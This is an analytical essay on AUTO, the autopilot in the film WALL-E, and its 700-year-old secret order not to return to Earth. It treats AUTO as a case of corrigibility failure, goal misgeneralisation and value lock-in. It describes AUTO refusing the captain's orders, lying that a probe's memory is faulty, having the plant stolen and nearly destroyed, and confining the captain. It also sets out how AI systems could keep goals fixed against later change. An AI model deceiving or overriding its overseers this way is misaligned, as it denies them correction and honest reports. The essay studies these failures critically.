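# WALL-E's Autopilot and the 700-Year-Old Order Not to Return to Earth

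## The film, the ship and the terms used here

*WALL-E* is an animated science-fiction film that Pixar made and Disney released in June 2008. Andrew Stanton directed it and wrote the screenplay with Jim Reardon, and it won the Academy Award for Best Animated Feature. Most of the film follows a romance between two robots, a rubbish compactor and a probe, but the plot depends on a third robot, AUTO. AUTO is the autopilot of a passenger starship, and it will not take its passengers back to Earth because the head of a company ordered it not to almost 700 years earlier.

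### The story

At the start of the twenty-second century, a corporation called Buy n Large runs the shops, banks, transport and apparently the government (an adviser addresses its chief executive as "Mr. President"). Rubbish covers the planet, so the company sends humanity into space on luxury starliners for a planned five years while an army of robots cleans up. In the empty cities, billboards still light up to advertise the grandest of these ships, the Axiom, with its round-the-clock service and fully automated crew.

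Seven centuries later, a single cleaning robot still works. WALL-E presses rubbish into cubes, takes home the odds and ends it likes, and has only a cockroach for company. Then a rocket lands and leaves behind EVE, a white, egg-shaped, heavily armed probe that searches for living plants. WALL-E falls in love with EVE and gives it a seedling from the rubbish heaps. EVE stores the seedling in its chest and goes dormant. When the rocket returns for EVE, WALL-E clings to the outside.

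The rocket takes them both to the Axiom. The passengers' descendants live there in hover chairs that follow lines on the floor. They talk to each other through screens, even when they are side by side, and can barely stand. Under the company's original plan, Operation Recolonize, a living plant like the one EVE found is the sign that people can go home. Once the captain puts it into a machine called the holo-detector, the ship will fly back by itself. But when the captain has EVE's chest opened, the plant is gone.

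WALL-E and EVE recover the plant. The captain decides to return to Earth, but AUTO refuses, shows him the old order, and confines him to his quarters. After a fight for control of the ship, the captain switches AUTO to manual, EVE gets the plant into the holo-detector, and the Axiom flies home. The passengers walk unsteadily out into the sunlight and take up farming.

### Who is who

AUTO is shaped like a ship's wheel with a camera lens at the hub. It hangs from a stem that slides along rails in the ceiling of the bridge, and it can lower itself through a hatch into the captain's quarters. Portraits of the former captains line the wall of the quarters, and AUTO is in the background of every one.

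GO-4 is AUTO's helper, a small robot that shoots around the ship in pneumatic tubes and can hold things in a beam. AUTO sends it instructions as electronic signals, and GO-4 steals the plant.

Captain McCrea nominally commands the Axiom, but the ship runs automatically. When he oversleeps, he complains that the morning announcements are the one thing he gets to do.

Shelby Forthright, the chief executive of Buy n Large, has been dead for centuries by the time of the story and appears only in recordings. In one, he cheerfully congratulates the captain on finding a plant and explains how to bring the ship home. In another, Directive A113, he is haggard and about to flee, and he tells the autopilots never to return to Earth. Both recordings are still in the ship's memory in 2805, and the first still plays at the press of a button.

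Story details follow the studio's published screenplay, which translates many of the robots' beeps into English. The screenplay differs slightly from the finished film. In the screenplay, WALL-E is "Wally", GO-4 is "Gopher", and neither the captain nor the chief executive has a name. In the film, the captain's name, McCrea, appears only on his portrait. These differences don't affect the argument.

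The descriptions of AUTO in the stage directions are weaker evidence of what it is like than its words and actions. When the captain grabs the wheel, for example, the screenplay describes AUTO as panicking. An animator could work from that word, but viewers never read it, and they might see only a machine trying to pull free. Where the script and film disagree, the film determines what happens in the story.

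### A five-year cruise in its 700th year

Typeset in the Future (2018), Dave Addey's study of the film's design and lettering, dates the Axiom's departure to 2105, based on the finished film. When McCrea asks when Forthright's order arrived, the ship's computer answers 2110. IMDb's quotations page for *WALL·E (2008)* includes this answer.

| Year | Event | Years since departure |
|---|---|---|
| 2105 | The Axiom leaves Earth for a five-year cruise | 0 |
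| 2110 | The cruise is due to end; Forthright orders the autopilots to stay away | 5 |
| 2805 | EVE brings a plant aboard; AUTO enforces the order | 700 |

The order reached the ship in the year it was due to return to Earth. Many of the people who had boarded in 2105 must still have been alive and expecting to land.

In the screenplay, Captain McCrea welcomes the passengers to "day 255,642 aboard the Axiom" and then notices that the ship's log lists the date as the 700th anniversary of the cruise. Seven hundred years, with leap days, come to about 255,670 days, so the anniversary is about a month early. Without leap days, his count would be 142 days too high, which suggests that whoever worked it out allowed for them.

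The company planned a cruise of five years, or about 1,826 days. The cruise has lasted 255,642 days, which is 140 times as long.

The order is a little younger than the voyage. Subtracting 2110 from 2805 gives 695 years, the same figure that appears in Typeset in the Future. The computer gives only a year, so the true age could be about a year more or less, and McCrea's "nearly 700 years" is fair. The plan to return governed the first five years of the voyage, and Forthright's order governed the other 695.

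The order went unrevised for 700 years. It is a bad order because the reason for it, that Earth was too toxic to live on, stopped being true at some point. Its age alone isn't the problem, since some rules are worth keeping that long. The film doesn't show when Earth became habitable again, which could have been shortly before EVE landed or centuries earlier.

### The number A113

The order's number, A113, is a joke among animators that the story doesn't explain. A113 was the character animation classroom at the California Institute of the Arts. According to CalArts' *Vulture Video Tackles the Meaning of ‘A113’*, John Lasseter, Brad Bird, Pete Docter and Andrew Stanton, the director of *WALL-E*, all studied there; the room is now a graphic design studio. Bird was the first former student to hide the number in a film, a practice that Lasseter, then chief creative officer at Pixar, explains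 in E! Online's *The Story Behind the Mysterious Number*.

Pixar's directors have kept using A113. Typeset in the Future finds it on a car's licence plate in *Toy Story*, on an underwater camera in *Finding Nemo* and, in Roman numerals, over a witch's door in *Brave*. *WALL-E* differs mainly in making it part of the plot. The number flashes on AUTO's lens whenever the autopilot detects the plant, so the audience learns to connect it with trouble before anyone explains it. But there is no reason to think that 112 directives came before it, or that the A belongs to a system of company codes.

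### Five terms

A *standing order* is an instruction that stays in force until someone with authority cancels it. If a hotel manager tells the night porter to admit nobody after ten, the porter turns people away every night until the manager changes the rule.

An *outdated order* is a standing order whose reason no longer holds. For example, a manager tells a porter to keep the doors shut because of a run of burglaries. The police catch the burglar in March, but in June the porter is still turning guests away. The order is outdated but still in force. The porter has not disobeyed anyone, and may never have heard about the arrest. Calling an order outdated therefore does not establish who should have noticed, or what the person carrying it out should do on finding out.

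A *principal* is a person or body whose instructions a machine, or an employee, ought to follow. The porter's principal is the manager. AUTO's is harder to identify, because it could be either the company whose chief executive gave the order or the captain who commands the ship. By 2805 only the captain is alive to give instructions.

*Corrigibility* is a system's willingness to let the right people correct it, change its goals or shut it down. An aircraft autopilot that disengages as soon as the pilot takes the controls is corrigible in that respect.

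Corrigibility is different from obedience. A machine can follow an instruction to the letter and, for that reason, resist anyone who tries to change the instruction, as AUTO does. Whether AUTO is corrigible also depends on who "the right people" are. If the captain is AUTO's principal, then AUTO's refusal to turn the ship round is a plain failure of corrigibility. If only Buy n Large could cancel the order, AUTO is being loyal to a principal that can no longer answer, and the failure lies partly with whoever gave nobody aboard the authority to cancel it.

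*Mundane failure* is harm from ordinary causes, such as poor instructions, neglect or dependence, without hostile intent. "Mundane" describes the cause of the harm, not its size. A dam that bursts because nobody inspected it for twenty years is a mundane failure, even if it does as much damage as a dam blown up by a saboteur.

### Two questions about AUTO

Does AUTO model obedience to outdated instructions? And is its failure mundane or malicious?

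A fictional case models a real one, as the term is used here, if it resembles the real one in the parts that matter, so that a person who understands AUTO would know what to look for in a real case. AUTO does not have to resemble any actual autopilot. The likeness would fail if AUTO went well beyond what Forthright ordered, because its conduct would then need some explanation other than the order. It would also be weak if the story worked only because of conditions that real cases rarely share, such as a chief executive whom nobody can reach and seven centuries without a correction.

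Critics who have considered AUTO's motives tend not to see malice in them. Typeset in the Future jokes that AUTO is an "Evil Space-Based Computer", then concludes that it is only following its programming "too literally". The review *WALL-E (2008, Directed by Andrew Stanton)* similarly argues that AUTO tries to prevent the return because its makers programmed it to and because, unlike WALL-E, it lacks the imagination to go beyond its programming. Both sources attribute the problem to AUTO's literalness or lack of imagination, and spend little time on the man who gave the order or the generations who left AUTO to run the ship.

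There is also evidence that AUTO is a villain. It has the plant removed in secret and locks up the captain, and anyone would call a human officer a villain for doing that to keep command. AUTO's motive is hard to establish because it has few lines. It does tell the captain that he will survive on the Axiom, but it appeals to its orders both before and after that. Whether to take this appeal at face value depends on whether the directive accounts for everything AUTO does.

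The answers could also differ. AUTO could be a fair model of an outdated order and still look like a villain, because a storyteller might give a machine with an ordinary failure a menacing red eye. Or AUTO might want control of the ship for its own sake and use Forthright's order as cover. It would then teach us little about old instructions, even if it quoted one faithfully.

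## What directive A113 orders and what it leaves out

Forthright's message to the autopilots is about a dozen hurried sentences long. He gives his reasons and then his commands, without connecting the two. A listener can work out that the ships should stay away because Earth is toxic, but Forthright doesn't tell the autopilots to come back if it stops being toxic.

### The message, line by line

Forthright first says that the clean-up of Earth has failed and that "rising toxicity levels" have made life there unsustainable. Both statements describe 2110, and he makes no forecast for any later year.

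He then cancels Operation Recolonize, which also ends the plant test. He gives the autopilots no other rule for deciding when to go back.

Next he says "Stay the course," an odd instruction for a ship that was due home that year. He presumably means that the ships should keep cruising. He adds that staying in space will "just be easier" than trying to fix the problem. The study guide Shmoop has almost the same line on its *WALL-E Duty Quotes* page, so the remark doesn't seem to be left over from a draft.

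An adviser off camera tells Shelby Forthright, the head of Buy n Large, that it is time to leave. Forthright then gives A113, which he calls an "override directive". He tells the autopilots to go to full autopilot, which ends the arrangement promised in the company's advertisements, where a captain and an autopilot would chart the course together. He tells them to take control of everything, but doesn't say what should happen to the captains or how much force is acceptable. Finally, he tells them twice not to return to Earth, then puts on a gas mask and runs.

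The command to take control of everything makes it hard to defend a narrow reading of the ban on returning, in which it applies only to the autopilots' own steering. Under that reading, an autopilot could obey the ban by declining to fly home while leaving the captain free to try, but a captain who can fly the ship to Earth still controls something.

### What Forthright left out

The order has no expiry date, although the cruise did. The company's five-year estimate had just turned out to be badly wrong, which was a good reason to give the order an end date too.

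Forthright also sets no condition for return and doesn't ask anyone to review the order. The probes that keep flying to Earth every year gather the evidence a review would need, but he doesn't say what anyone should do with a positive result.

Forthright doesn't say how to contact him or who may cancel the order after he is gone, so an autopilot would have had nobody to ask whether one plant was enough to justify returning to Earth. He could have named his office instead of himself, but that would have worked only while Buy n Large existed.

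The captains never hear about any of this. The screenplay labels the recording top secret and for the autopilot only, and on its page about the film, Pixar calls the order a "hidden mandate" unknown to all the crew. This omission probably did the most damage, because a captain who knew about the order could have made up for the other omissions. In 2130, for example, he could have asked what the order was for, tried to reach the company, or warned his successor. Instead the captains had only Forthright's cheerful earlier recording about going home.

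Forthright's hurry excuses some of these gaps but doesn't explain why no second message followed. The film doesn't show whether anyone at the company was left to send one.

### The clause that isn't there

Some accounts of the film describe the order as conditional. *Human crisis*, an essay on an Emory University course site, includes, in quotation marks, an instruction to prevent any return "unless, sometime in the near future, life is proven sustainable". The screenplay has no such clause, and AUTO doesn't mention one when it repeats its orders to McCrea in the dialogue reproduced on IMDb.

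The words probably come from the fan-run Disney Villains Wiki, which has nearly the same sentence but marks it as a paraphrase with "basically". Both pages claim that AUTO misread the order. In the wiki's version, AUTO mistook a conditional ban for an absolute one. The essay seems to have muddled this, because the misreading it attributes to AUTO still contains an "unless", and an autopilot that believed it would have had to consider the plant. Even the invented clause would not clearly have covered 2805, because it refers to "the near future" and the order was given 695 years earlier, in 2110.

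Pixar Wiki's *Directive A-113* correctly describes a ban without exceptions, but it overstates Forthright's message by adding that Earth could never be habitable again.

The best argument for reading a condition into the order is that Forthright gives toxicity as his reason, so a sensible employee would take the ban to last only as long as the toxicity. But that employee would also remember that Forthright had just cancelled the old plan, which explicitly made return conditional on a living plant. This is some evidence that a plant was no longer enough.

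The clause isn't real, so AUTO read the order correctly, and the fault is in what Forthright told it. If the clause were real, AUTO would have misunderstood or ignored its instructions, and the remedy would be a machine that reads them better.

### Outdated, or bad from the start?

The ban on returning to Earth looks reasonable for 2110, though it later became outdated. Forthright wore an oxygen vest while recording the message and needed a gas mask to leave, so he probably believed what he said about toxicity. Passengers who landed that year might have died. McCrea calls the plant "living proof he was wrong", but a plant alive in 2805 doesn't show what the air was like in 2110.

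Other parts of the order were already bad when he gave it. He gave up on repairing the planet because staying away was easier, and he hid the decision from the people it affected. *Human crisis* objects more convincingly here that one company chief decided humanity's future without any legal or political check.

The word "easier" also leaves the reason for the order unclear, which is a problem if the machine is supposed to follow that reason instead of the wording. The order lapsed when the air cleared if the reason was toxicity, but if it was convenience, the order arguably still held in 2805, because people who can barely stand would find life in a hover chair easier than farming. A machine that tried to serve Forthright's purposes could therefore still have had an argument for refusing to turn round.

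A review every ten years would have dealt with the outdated ban, but not with the secrecy or the transfer of all control. Preventing those would have required someone who could object in 2110.

### How long does a reason last?

Suppose the reason for an order has the same small chance, *p*, of lapsing each year. The chance that it still holds after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After 695 years, that is about 50% if *p* is 0.1% and about 3% if *p* is 0.5%. These rates are invented, and nothing in the film supports one over the other.

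| Invented chance of lapsing each year | Still holds after 10 years | After 100 years | After 695 years | Average years obeying a lapsed order, without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 50% | about 194 |
| 0.5% | 95% | 61% | 3% | about 500 |

The last column is an average over all cases, including those in which the reason never lapses. At either rate, the order looks safe for a decade, so the person who gives it has little reason to worry and may never see it fail.

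If somebody checks the reason for the order every ten years and cancels the order if the reason no longer holds, the ship follows an outdated order for at most ten years. The average is about five years, because the reason could lapse at any point between two checks. With a check every fifty years, the figures are fifty and about twenty-five. The limit is the same whether the yearly chance of a lapse is 0.1% or 0.5%, which matters because Forthright had no way of knowing the chance. Unreliable checks also help. If each ten-yearly check notices a lapse only half the time, the average delay is about fifteen years.

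The constant rate is the least realistic part of the example. A poisoned planet would probably recover slowly, so a lapse would be unlikely in the first century and more likely later. A reason can also come back after it has lapsed. Both points favor more than one review.

In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill argues more broadly for leaving room to revise. He says that people who lock in today's best guesses risk locking in errors they can't yet see.

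### A better order, and its problems

Forthright could have said something like this:

> Stay away from Earth for now, because the air is poisonous. Send probes every year, and show the captain everything they find. If they find living plants at three separate sites, and air that people can breathe without masks, the captain may take the ship home. Whatever they find, the captain must review this order in 2120 and every ten years after that, and the order ends unless the captain renews it. If Buy n Large doesn't answer for a year, the captain may change or cancel it. Play this message to every new captain.

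This closes the gaps, but somebody now has to judge whether the condition is met. In the film, the case for going home rests on one seedling, which shows that something can grow in one spot, but not that thousands of people could breathe the air and feed themselves. EVE's recordings from the surface dismay McCrea, who sees no grass or blue sky in them. A cautious captain might have waited for more evidence, though requiring three sites is arbitrary too. It also matters who sees the evidence first, and on the Axiom that is AUTO, which has orders to stay away.

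Reviewers can also wrongly declare Earth safe. If Earth stays toxic for all 695 years and each review has a 1% chance of this error (another invented number), the chance of at least one false all-clear in 69 reviews is about 50%. Forthright's original order never carries that risk. Sending a small landing party ahead of the ship would make a false all-clear much less harmful.

In the version above, the ban ends if nobody remembers to hold the review, and only the captain's judgement then keeps the ship from landing on a poisoned planet. If the ban instead continued by default, a few centuries of forgotten reviews would have the same effect as A113.

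The captain's new powers could also cause trouble. A captain who wanted to cancel the order might decide too quickly that the company had stopped answering. Another might renew it every ten years because he was comfortable. McCrea, for example, takes it rather well when the plant first goes missing and he thinks the trip is off.

### How a machine could keep an order for centuries

In many organisations, a bad order eventually lapses without anyone planning it, because people forget it, lose the paperwork or retire. On the Axiom, one captain replaced another, but AUTO stayed at the wheel and the recording of the order still played.

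In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to fix an institution's goals for millions of years, far longer than the 700 years in WALL-E. They don't claim that anyone will do it. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They posted the paper in 2022, and the research organisation Forethought released it in 2023.

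Their argument starts with storing several copies of each instruction. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of damage between two checks. A majority vote among three copies fails only if at least two are damaged, and the chance of that is about 0.03%. With five copies, the chance of failure is about 0.001%. (These figures are illustrative and assume that the copies fail independently.) After each check, the machine replaces the damaged copies, so errors don't build up. Calculations can be protected in the same way if several pieces of hardware perform each step and pass on the most common answer. Keeping copies in distant places guards against fires and earthquakes.

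A113 is easy to store because it fits on one line. Finnveden and colleagues are more concerned with complicated goals, such as preserving democracy, which somebody has to interpret in situations nobody foresaw. They suggest storing whole artificial minds that understand the goal and starting a fresh copy to judge each hard case.

A machine can store an order accurately and still not follow it accurately. A machine that acts in the world has to learn, and what it learns could change its goals or how it understands them. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes several precautions. An institution could keep resetting its systems to a tested state, or have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. It could brief several copies differently and compare their decisions. At the extreme, it could halt technological and social change so that its systems never faced a new situation. Life on the Axiom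 is close to this. When McCrea asks for a status report on seven items, from the reactor to the laundry, the ship's computer answers "unchanged" to every one.

The goal also needs protection from people who want a different one. Past regimes have fallen to invasion, revolt, new technology and the deaths of their leaders. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution with overwhelming power and loyal AI could withstand all of these. It would have no rival strong enough to invade, its leaders need not age, and its machines could do all the essential work and watch everyone else. AUTO has some of these protections on a small scale, since robots run the ship and it has no neighbours. But there is only one AUTO, and a person can end its control by flipping a manual switch.

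Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, but they are less sure that AI systems would keep their goals, because they can't rule out every source of drift. They also assume that somebody has already learned how to give an AI the intended goal, which they admit is an unsolved problem. The majority votes work against random errors, but copies with the same design flaw would all make the same mistake, so a vote wouldn't catch it.

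The economist Robin Hanson replied to a similar argument by MacAskill in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022). He summarises it as a chain in which AI is immortal, so its values never change, and some organisation then uses it to take over the world. The first step is doubtful, since a program that never dies can still change. The last step is also doubtful, because nobody chose the spread of farming or the rise of large states, and an institution that refuses to adapt may lose to rivals that adapt. The reply in *AGI and Lock-in* depends on the institution already being dominant. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill says institutions enforced by AGI are fairly likely within our lifetimes, though he isn't confident that they will happen.

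These objections matter more for preserving complicated values over millions of years than for preserving one sentence on one isolated ship. Long preservation also doesn't have to mean a permanent ban. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could resist every change except those from a few approved sources, such as a vote. The methods that can keep "do not return" intact for 695 years could also preserve a review date.

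## Which orders AUTO obeys and which it refuses

As far as the film shows, nothing tests Forthright's ban for 695 years, until EVE returns with a plant. Within about a day, AUTO has misled Captain McCrea and confined him to his quarters, and GO-4 has taken the plant twice. Yet AUTO also obeys several of McCrea's orders that day, including one to reveal the ban.

### The plant disappears

GO-4 is the first to find out about the plant. While scanning the probes in the docking bay, it sees the plant light on EVE's chest, and alarms go off across the dock. GO-4 drives EVE up to the bridge, where AUTO scans the probe again. "A113" flashes on AUTO's lens, and the two robots exchange electronic signals, which the screenplay leaves untranslated. AUTO wakes the captain only after this exchange.

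AUTO reports the find to McCrea, who interrupts it three times, first for coffee, then for protocol, then because he has noticed how late it is. AUTO keeps trying and eventually tells him that "Probe One has returned positive." When McCrea tries to start the Operation Recolonize manual by talking to it, AUTO opens the book for him. But EVE's chest is empty. McCrea asks for a scan to make sure, and AUTO answers, "Contains no specimen. Probe's memory is faulty."

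The first half of that answer is true, but the second is false. EVE's memory works well enough for McCrea to watch its recordings that night, including one of WALL-E handing over the plant.

Later that day, WALL-E and EVE watch from the shadows as GO-4 puts the plant into an escape pod. WALL-E climbs in to get it, GO-4 launches the pod, and WALL-E finds a self-destruct countdown running. He escapes with the plant before the pod blows up. Nothing suggests that GO-4 knew WALL-E was inside.

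The audience never sees AUTO order the theft, but we can safely infer that it did, because AUTO and GO-4 had just conferred, GO-4 acts on AUTO's signals later in the film, and nobody else aboard had a reason to take the plant. In an earlier version of the story, AUTO took the plant itself and then watched old recordings of the clean-up going wrong. Stanton cut this to keep the reason for the theft a mystery. The deleted scene shows who the filmmakers had in mind as the thief, though it doesn't prove what happens in the finished film.

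GO-4 most likely took the plant while AUTO was waking McCrea, since the film doesn't show the bridge then. If so, AUTO already knew EVE's chest was empty when it announced a positive probe.

The film supports two explanations for why AUTO announces the probe at all. The dock had already gone into alarm and a button with a plant symbol was flashing on the bridge, so it may have been easier to explain away a false alarm than to say nothing. Or AUTO may report every probe because that is part of its job.

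A January 2023 blog post, *A festive muse on the central alignment problem of WALL-E*, raises the possibility that earlier probes also found plants and that AUTO got rid of those too. McCrea says no probe has ever come back positive, but he might not know. The thick dust on the manual is weak evidence that no recent captain got as far as he did, and it wouldn't rule out a theft before any captain heard about the probe.

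That night McCrea is reading about farms when AUTO comes down through the ceiling, switches off his screen and wishes him good night. AUTO may be trying to stop him learning about Earth, or it may just be sending him to bed. If it is trying to stop him, it doesn't try hard, because McCrea whispers to the ship's computer and carries on reading.

### The standoff

EVE then brings McCrea the plant, and he calls AUTO down to his quarters. AUTO replies, "Aye-aye, sir," and comes. McCrea tells it to start the holo-detector, but AUTO says this isn't necessary and asks for the plant. When McCrea heads for the lift to do it himself, AUTO blocks the way and tells him they can't go home and the reasons are classified.

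McCrea orders AUTO to tell him. After a pause, AUTO says "Aye-aye, sir" again and plays Forthright's message, which is labeled for autopilots only. According to Shmoop's *scene 19 summary*, AUTO "has to comply" with this order, but the scene shows only that it does. AUTO may have paused to weigh two instructions, or the pause may just be there for suspense.

When McCrea points out that nearly 700 years have passed, AUTO repeats its orders. McCrea then holds up the plant, green and growing, as proof that Forthright was wrong, and AUTO answers, "Irrelevant, Captain." IMDb lists the same exchange from the finished film.

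McCrea announces that they are going home today. AUTO summons GO-4, which snatches the plant from him and throws it down the rubbish chute. WALL-E is climbing the chute and comes out with the plant on its head. It refuses to hand the plant over and shuts it in its chest. AUTO tasers WALL-E, burning out its circuits, and it falls back down the chute. GO-4 drops the switched-off EVE in after it. AUTO then cuts McCrea's communications and power and confines him to quarters.

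At this point AUTO has used weapons only on robots. It has blocked McCrea, robbed him and locked him in, but it hasn't hurt him.

| Instruction | Source | What AUTO does |
|---|---|---|
| Do not return to Earth | Forthright | Obeys throughout |
| Take control of everything | Forthright | Runs the ship, but openly overrules McCrea only over the plant and the return |
| For autopilots only | Label on the recording | Obeys until McCrea orders it to explain |
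| Scan EVE | McCrea | Obeys, then adds a false explanation |
| Come down to my quarters | McCrea | Obeys |
| Start the holo-detector | McCrea | Refuses |
| Get out of my way | McCrea | Refuses |
| Tell me what's classified | McCrea | Obeys after a pause |
| We are going home today | McCrea | Refuses and uses force |

AUTO refuses McCrea's orders only when obeying them would help the ship return to Earth. It puts the ban on returning above the captain's authority, but it will reveal classified information if he directly orders it to.

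### A commander who can't be replaced

One of the three explanations the blog post raises for this behaviour is that the Axiom works like part of a modern military fleet. The captain commands the ship, but somebody else commands the fleet and outranks him. AUTO follows its highest-ranking order, which is still Forthright's. McCrea has never heard of that order, so he thinks nobody outranks him.

This fits most of the table. It explains why AUTO calls McCrea "sir" while refusing to do what he says, and why it keeps referring to its orders. The secrecy label looks like an exception, because it presumably came from the company too. But Forthright called only A113 an override directive, so AUTO may have treated A113 as outranking the captain and the label as an ordinary rule that the captain could set aside.

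An order normally stays in force after the person who gave it dies, but a successor can cancel it. AUTO recognises no successor to Forthright, so his order keeps its priority.

The blog post suggests that AUTO's makers forgot to allow for changes of leadership, and that a living captain should perhaps outrank a superior who is long dead. But if the captain gained that authority as soon as the superior died, and Forthright had died a week after recording the message, the captain could have flown everyone down into poisonous air. It would be safer to let the captain overrule the order only after the company had stopped answering.

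The chain of command doesn't explain AUTO's lie about EVE's memory. An officer with secret orders can refuse to discuss them without making up a story. AUTO blamed the probe at first, but it could have refused to explain, as it did that evening when it told McCrea the reason was classified.

### Did AUTO learn the wrong goal?

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a machine learns a different goal in training from the one its makers intended. Both goals lead to the same behaviour during training, so nobody notices. When conditions change, the machine competently pursues the wrong goal.

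For example, a delivery robot trained in a building where the post room always has a red door might learn to look for red doors. In a second building, where the broom cupboard has a red door, it would carry every parcel safely up the stairs and leave it in the cupboard. The robot still has all its skills, but it uses them to reach the wrong place.

The blog post briefly compares the years before A113 to AUTO's training and the years after to its use in the real world. At first, AUTO's real goal matched what the captain thought it was. After the order, the two differed, but nobody aboard found out until EVE brought back the plant.

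But the two goals diverged because Forthright gave AUTO a new order not to return to Earth and hid it from the captains. McCrea is wrong about AUTO's goal because he doesn't know about the order. AUTO is doing what it was explicitly told to do, whereas the delivery robot learned the wrong lesson in training and looks for red doors, which its makers never told it to do.

A closer fit needs some backstory. Suppose AUTO's makers wanted it to look after the passengers, and trained it on ships where following the company's orders always did that. AUTO could have learned to obey the company instead, and nobody would have noticed until obeying the company harmed the passengers.

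AUTO may have learned the wrong goal, but the film never shows how it was made. Buy n Large could just as easily have built it to obey the company, in which case it works as designed. The difference matters for preventing another AUTO. If it learned the wrong goal, its makers should have tested it in situations where the company's orders conflicted with the passengers' welfare, but if they built it to obey, such a test would only have confirmed that it did.

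### Serving a company that no longer exists

The third explanation shifts the blame to Buy n Large. Before the Axiom leaves Earth, the good of humanity already conflicts with the motives of a company that controls everything, and AUTO is still acting for that company centuries later. The blog post calls this a kinder view of AUTO and an example of lock-in.

This account explains well where the order came from, but it is less convincing about what AUTO is trying to do. AUTO never mentions Buy n Large, its customers or its profits. The only benefit it claims for staying in space is McCrea's survival.

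An autopilot that served the company's interests would also have to work out what those interests were in 2805. Buy n Large had planned to bring people home until the clean-up failed, and it might well have returned to that plan once plants were growing. A loyal employee who could no longer reach head office would at least wonder about this, but AUTO dismisses the plant without considering what Forthright would have thought of it.

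So AUTO obeys the company's last instruction, even though following it may no longer have helped the company. This explanation is close to the chain-of-command one, but it adds that nobody outside the company had any say in who was in charge.

### The case for AUTO's caution

AUTO's refusal is easier to defend than its conduct, because the one seedling is weak evidence that anything can grow in the open. WALL-E finds it inside a refrigerator after cutting through the door. EVE searches the area and finds no plant until WALL-E hands her this one. Four other probes return to the Axiom on the same rocket, and none has found anything.

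Earth also looks dangerous. Sandstorms strong enough to disorient EVE sweep through the city, and WALL-E has a warning light for them. There is a lake of sludge, and the screenplay includes toxic storms. As the critical essay *WALL-E (2008, Directed by Andrew Stanton)* complains, the film reveals almost nothing about conditions outside WALL-E's city. McCrea knows no more about them than the film reveals when he decides to bring everyone home.

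The passengers are badly prepared for farming. McCrea thinks pizza grows on plants. Shmoop's *What's Up With the Ending?* says the passengers have no idea how to survive and will find life harder than they expect, but it finds some hope in the plants that appear beyond the city in the last shot.

After a test screening in 2007, Stanton had the impression that about half the audience had the same worry, that the humans would fail to cope on Earth and die out. Pixar added an animated credits sequence to make the hopeful ending clearer. It shows the humans rediscovering fire, irrigation and farming. Its director, Jim Capobianco, told the website Art of the Title in 2009 that its main goal was to finish the story and show that the humans would survive.

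About half of a test audience apparently expected the return to end in disaster, even though they had seen more of Earth than McCrea had. They were judging a story, and they weren't a panel of ecologists. The credits show that the return worked out, but that doesn't make it a safe decision on the evidence McCrea had at the time.

AUTO never argues to McCrea that one plant isn't enough to show that Earth is safe. When he shows it the plant, it says that the plant is irrelevant, and presumably more plants wouldn't change its answer. Its remark about surviving on the Axiom comes closest to an argument about safety, but AUTO then goes straight back to its directive.

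AUTO also never proposes another survey, although the Axiom sends probes to Earth every year. Some invented numbers illustrate how useful one could have been. Suppose that before EVE's trip there is a 10% chance that people can live on Earth. If they can, a survey has a 50% chance of finding a plant. If they can't, the chance is 5%, because some plants survive where people wouldn't.

By Bayes' rule, which updates a probability using new evidence, one plant raises the chance that Earth is habitable from 10% to about 53%. That is hardly high enough to justify landing, since the passengers can barely stand. Finding a plant in a second survey would raise the chance to about 92%, while finding nothing would lower it to about 37%. This assumes the two surveys are independent, so the second probe should go somewhere else. With these numbers, AUTO is right not to leave for Earth at once, but it is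 wrong to call the plant irrelevant.

A field of plants grows just outside the city. A second survey might have found it and given McCrea a much better case for going home.

GO-4's attempt to destroy the plant is even harder to reconcile with caution. GO-4 sends it off in an exploding pod, whereas an autopilot worried about weak evidence would keep the specimen to find out where it came from and whether it could survive outside a boot. AUTO also tells McCrea that the probe is faulty, which gives him a reason to distrust the next positive result as well.

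### Where the lie fits in

Caution could justify the ban on returning to Earth, but AUTO acts as though the ban needs no justification. It does not reconsider the order after 695 years, even when there is a living plant. Critics of the film have noticed this literal-mindedness.

AUTO is much less literal about how to carry out the order. Forthright didn't tell it to steal plants or to blame a working probe. AUTO may take the command to control everything as permission to do whatever keeps the ship away from Earth. It may need a cover story to protect a secret, or it may expect the captain to resist if he learns the truth, as he does. The film doesn't reveal which explanation is right, but under each one AUTO has to work out for itself what would protect the order.

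AUTO has had centuries to stop the probes, dismantle the holo-detector or erase the recording that explains how to go home. As far as the film shows, it leaves them all in working order and acts only when a plant turns up. A machine determined to make return impossible would have been more thorough, unless it lacked the means. AUTO seems to wait until someone tries to return, and then lies about having what they need to do it.

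The blog post also calls AUTO deceptive, mainly because it never told McCrea about the recording and was reluctant to play it. Those are weak examples, because the recording was labeled for AUTO only. The false diagnosis of EVE is a better example, since no instruction in the film required it.

If AUTO had told McCrea about A113 as soon as EVE returned, instead of lying, McCrea could have argued with it while the plant was still safe. AUTO might still have refused to turn round, but the captain would have known why.

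AUTO tells the truth when McCrea orders it to explain itself. But McCrea knows to ask only because EVE has brought the plant back and AUTO has let slip that something is classified. If the plant had blown up with the escape pod, McCrea would have gone on believing that EVE was broken.

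## Switching AUTO off with an untrained captain

AUTO has locked McCrea in his quarters and cut the power, but McCrea knows what it is trying to do. EVE and WALL-E have escaped from the rubbish depot with the plant, and the ship's security system puts a "wanted" picture of them and the plant on the artificial sky outside his window. McCrea pulls out the wires under his console and gets it working. He asks the two robots over the intercom to bring the plant to the holo-detector on the pool deck, and then AUTO cuts him off.

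McCrea then sets a trap. He projects a frame from EVE's recordings that shows WALL-E holding the plant, stands in front of it so that he seems to be holding the plant, and calls the bridge to gloat. AUTO replies, "Not possible." It has also seen the wanted picture, which gives it good reason to think the plant is somewhere else, but it comes down anyway. AUTO is easy to lure away from the controls because it leaves whatever it is doing when it sees a plant.

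### The fight for the wheel

McCrea grabs AUTO's wheel in the dark and hangs on while AUTO drags him up through the ceiling to the bridge. GO-4 charges at him, and he kicks it out of the window, smashing it on the deck below. He manages to hit the holo-detector button, and the hover chairs carry thousands of passengers to the pool deck, some of them straight from bed.

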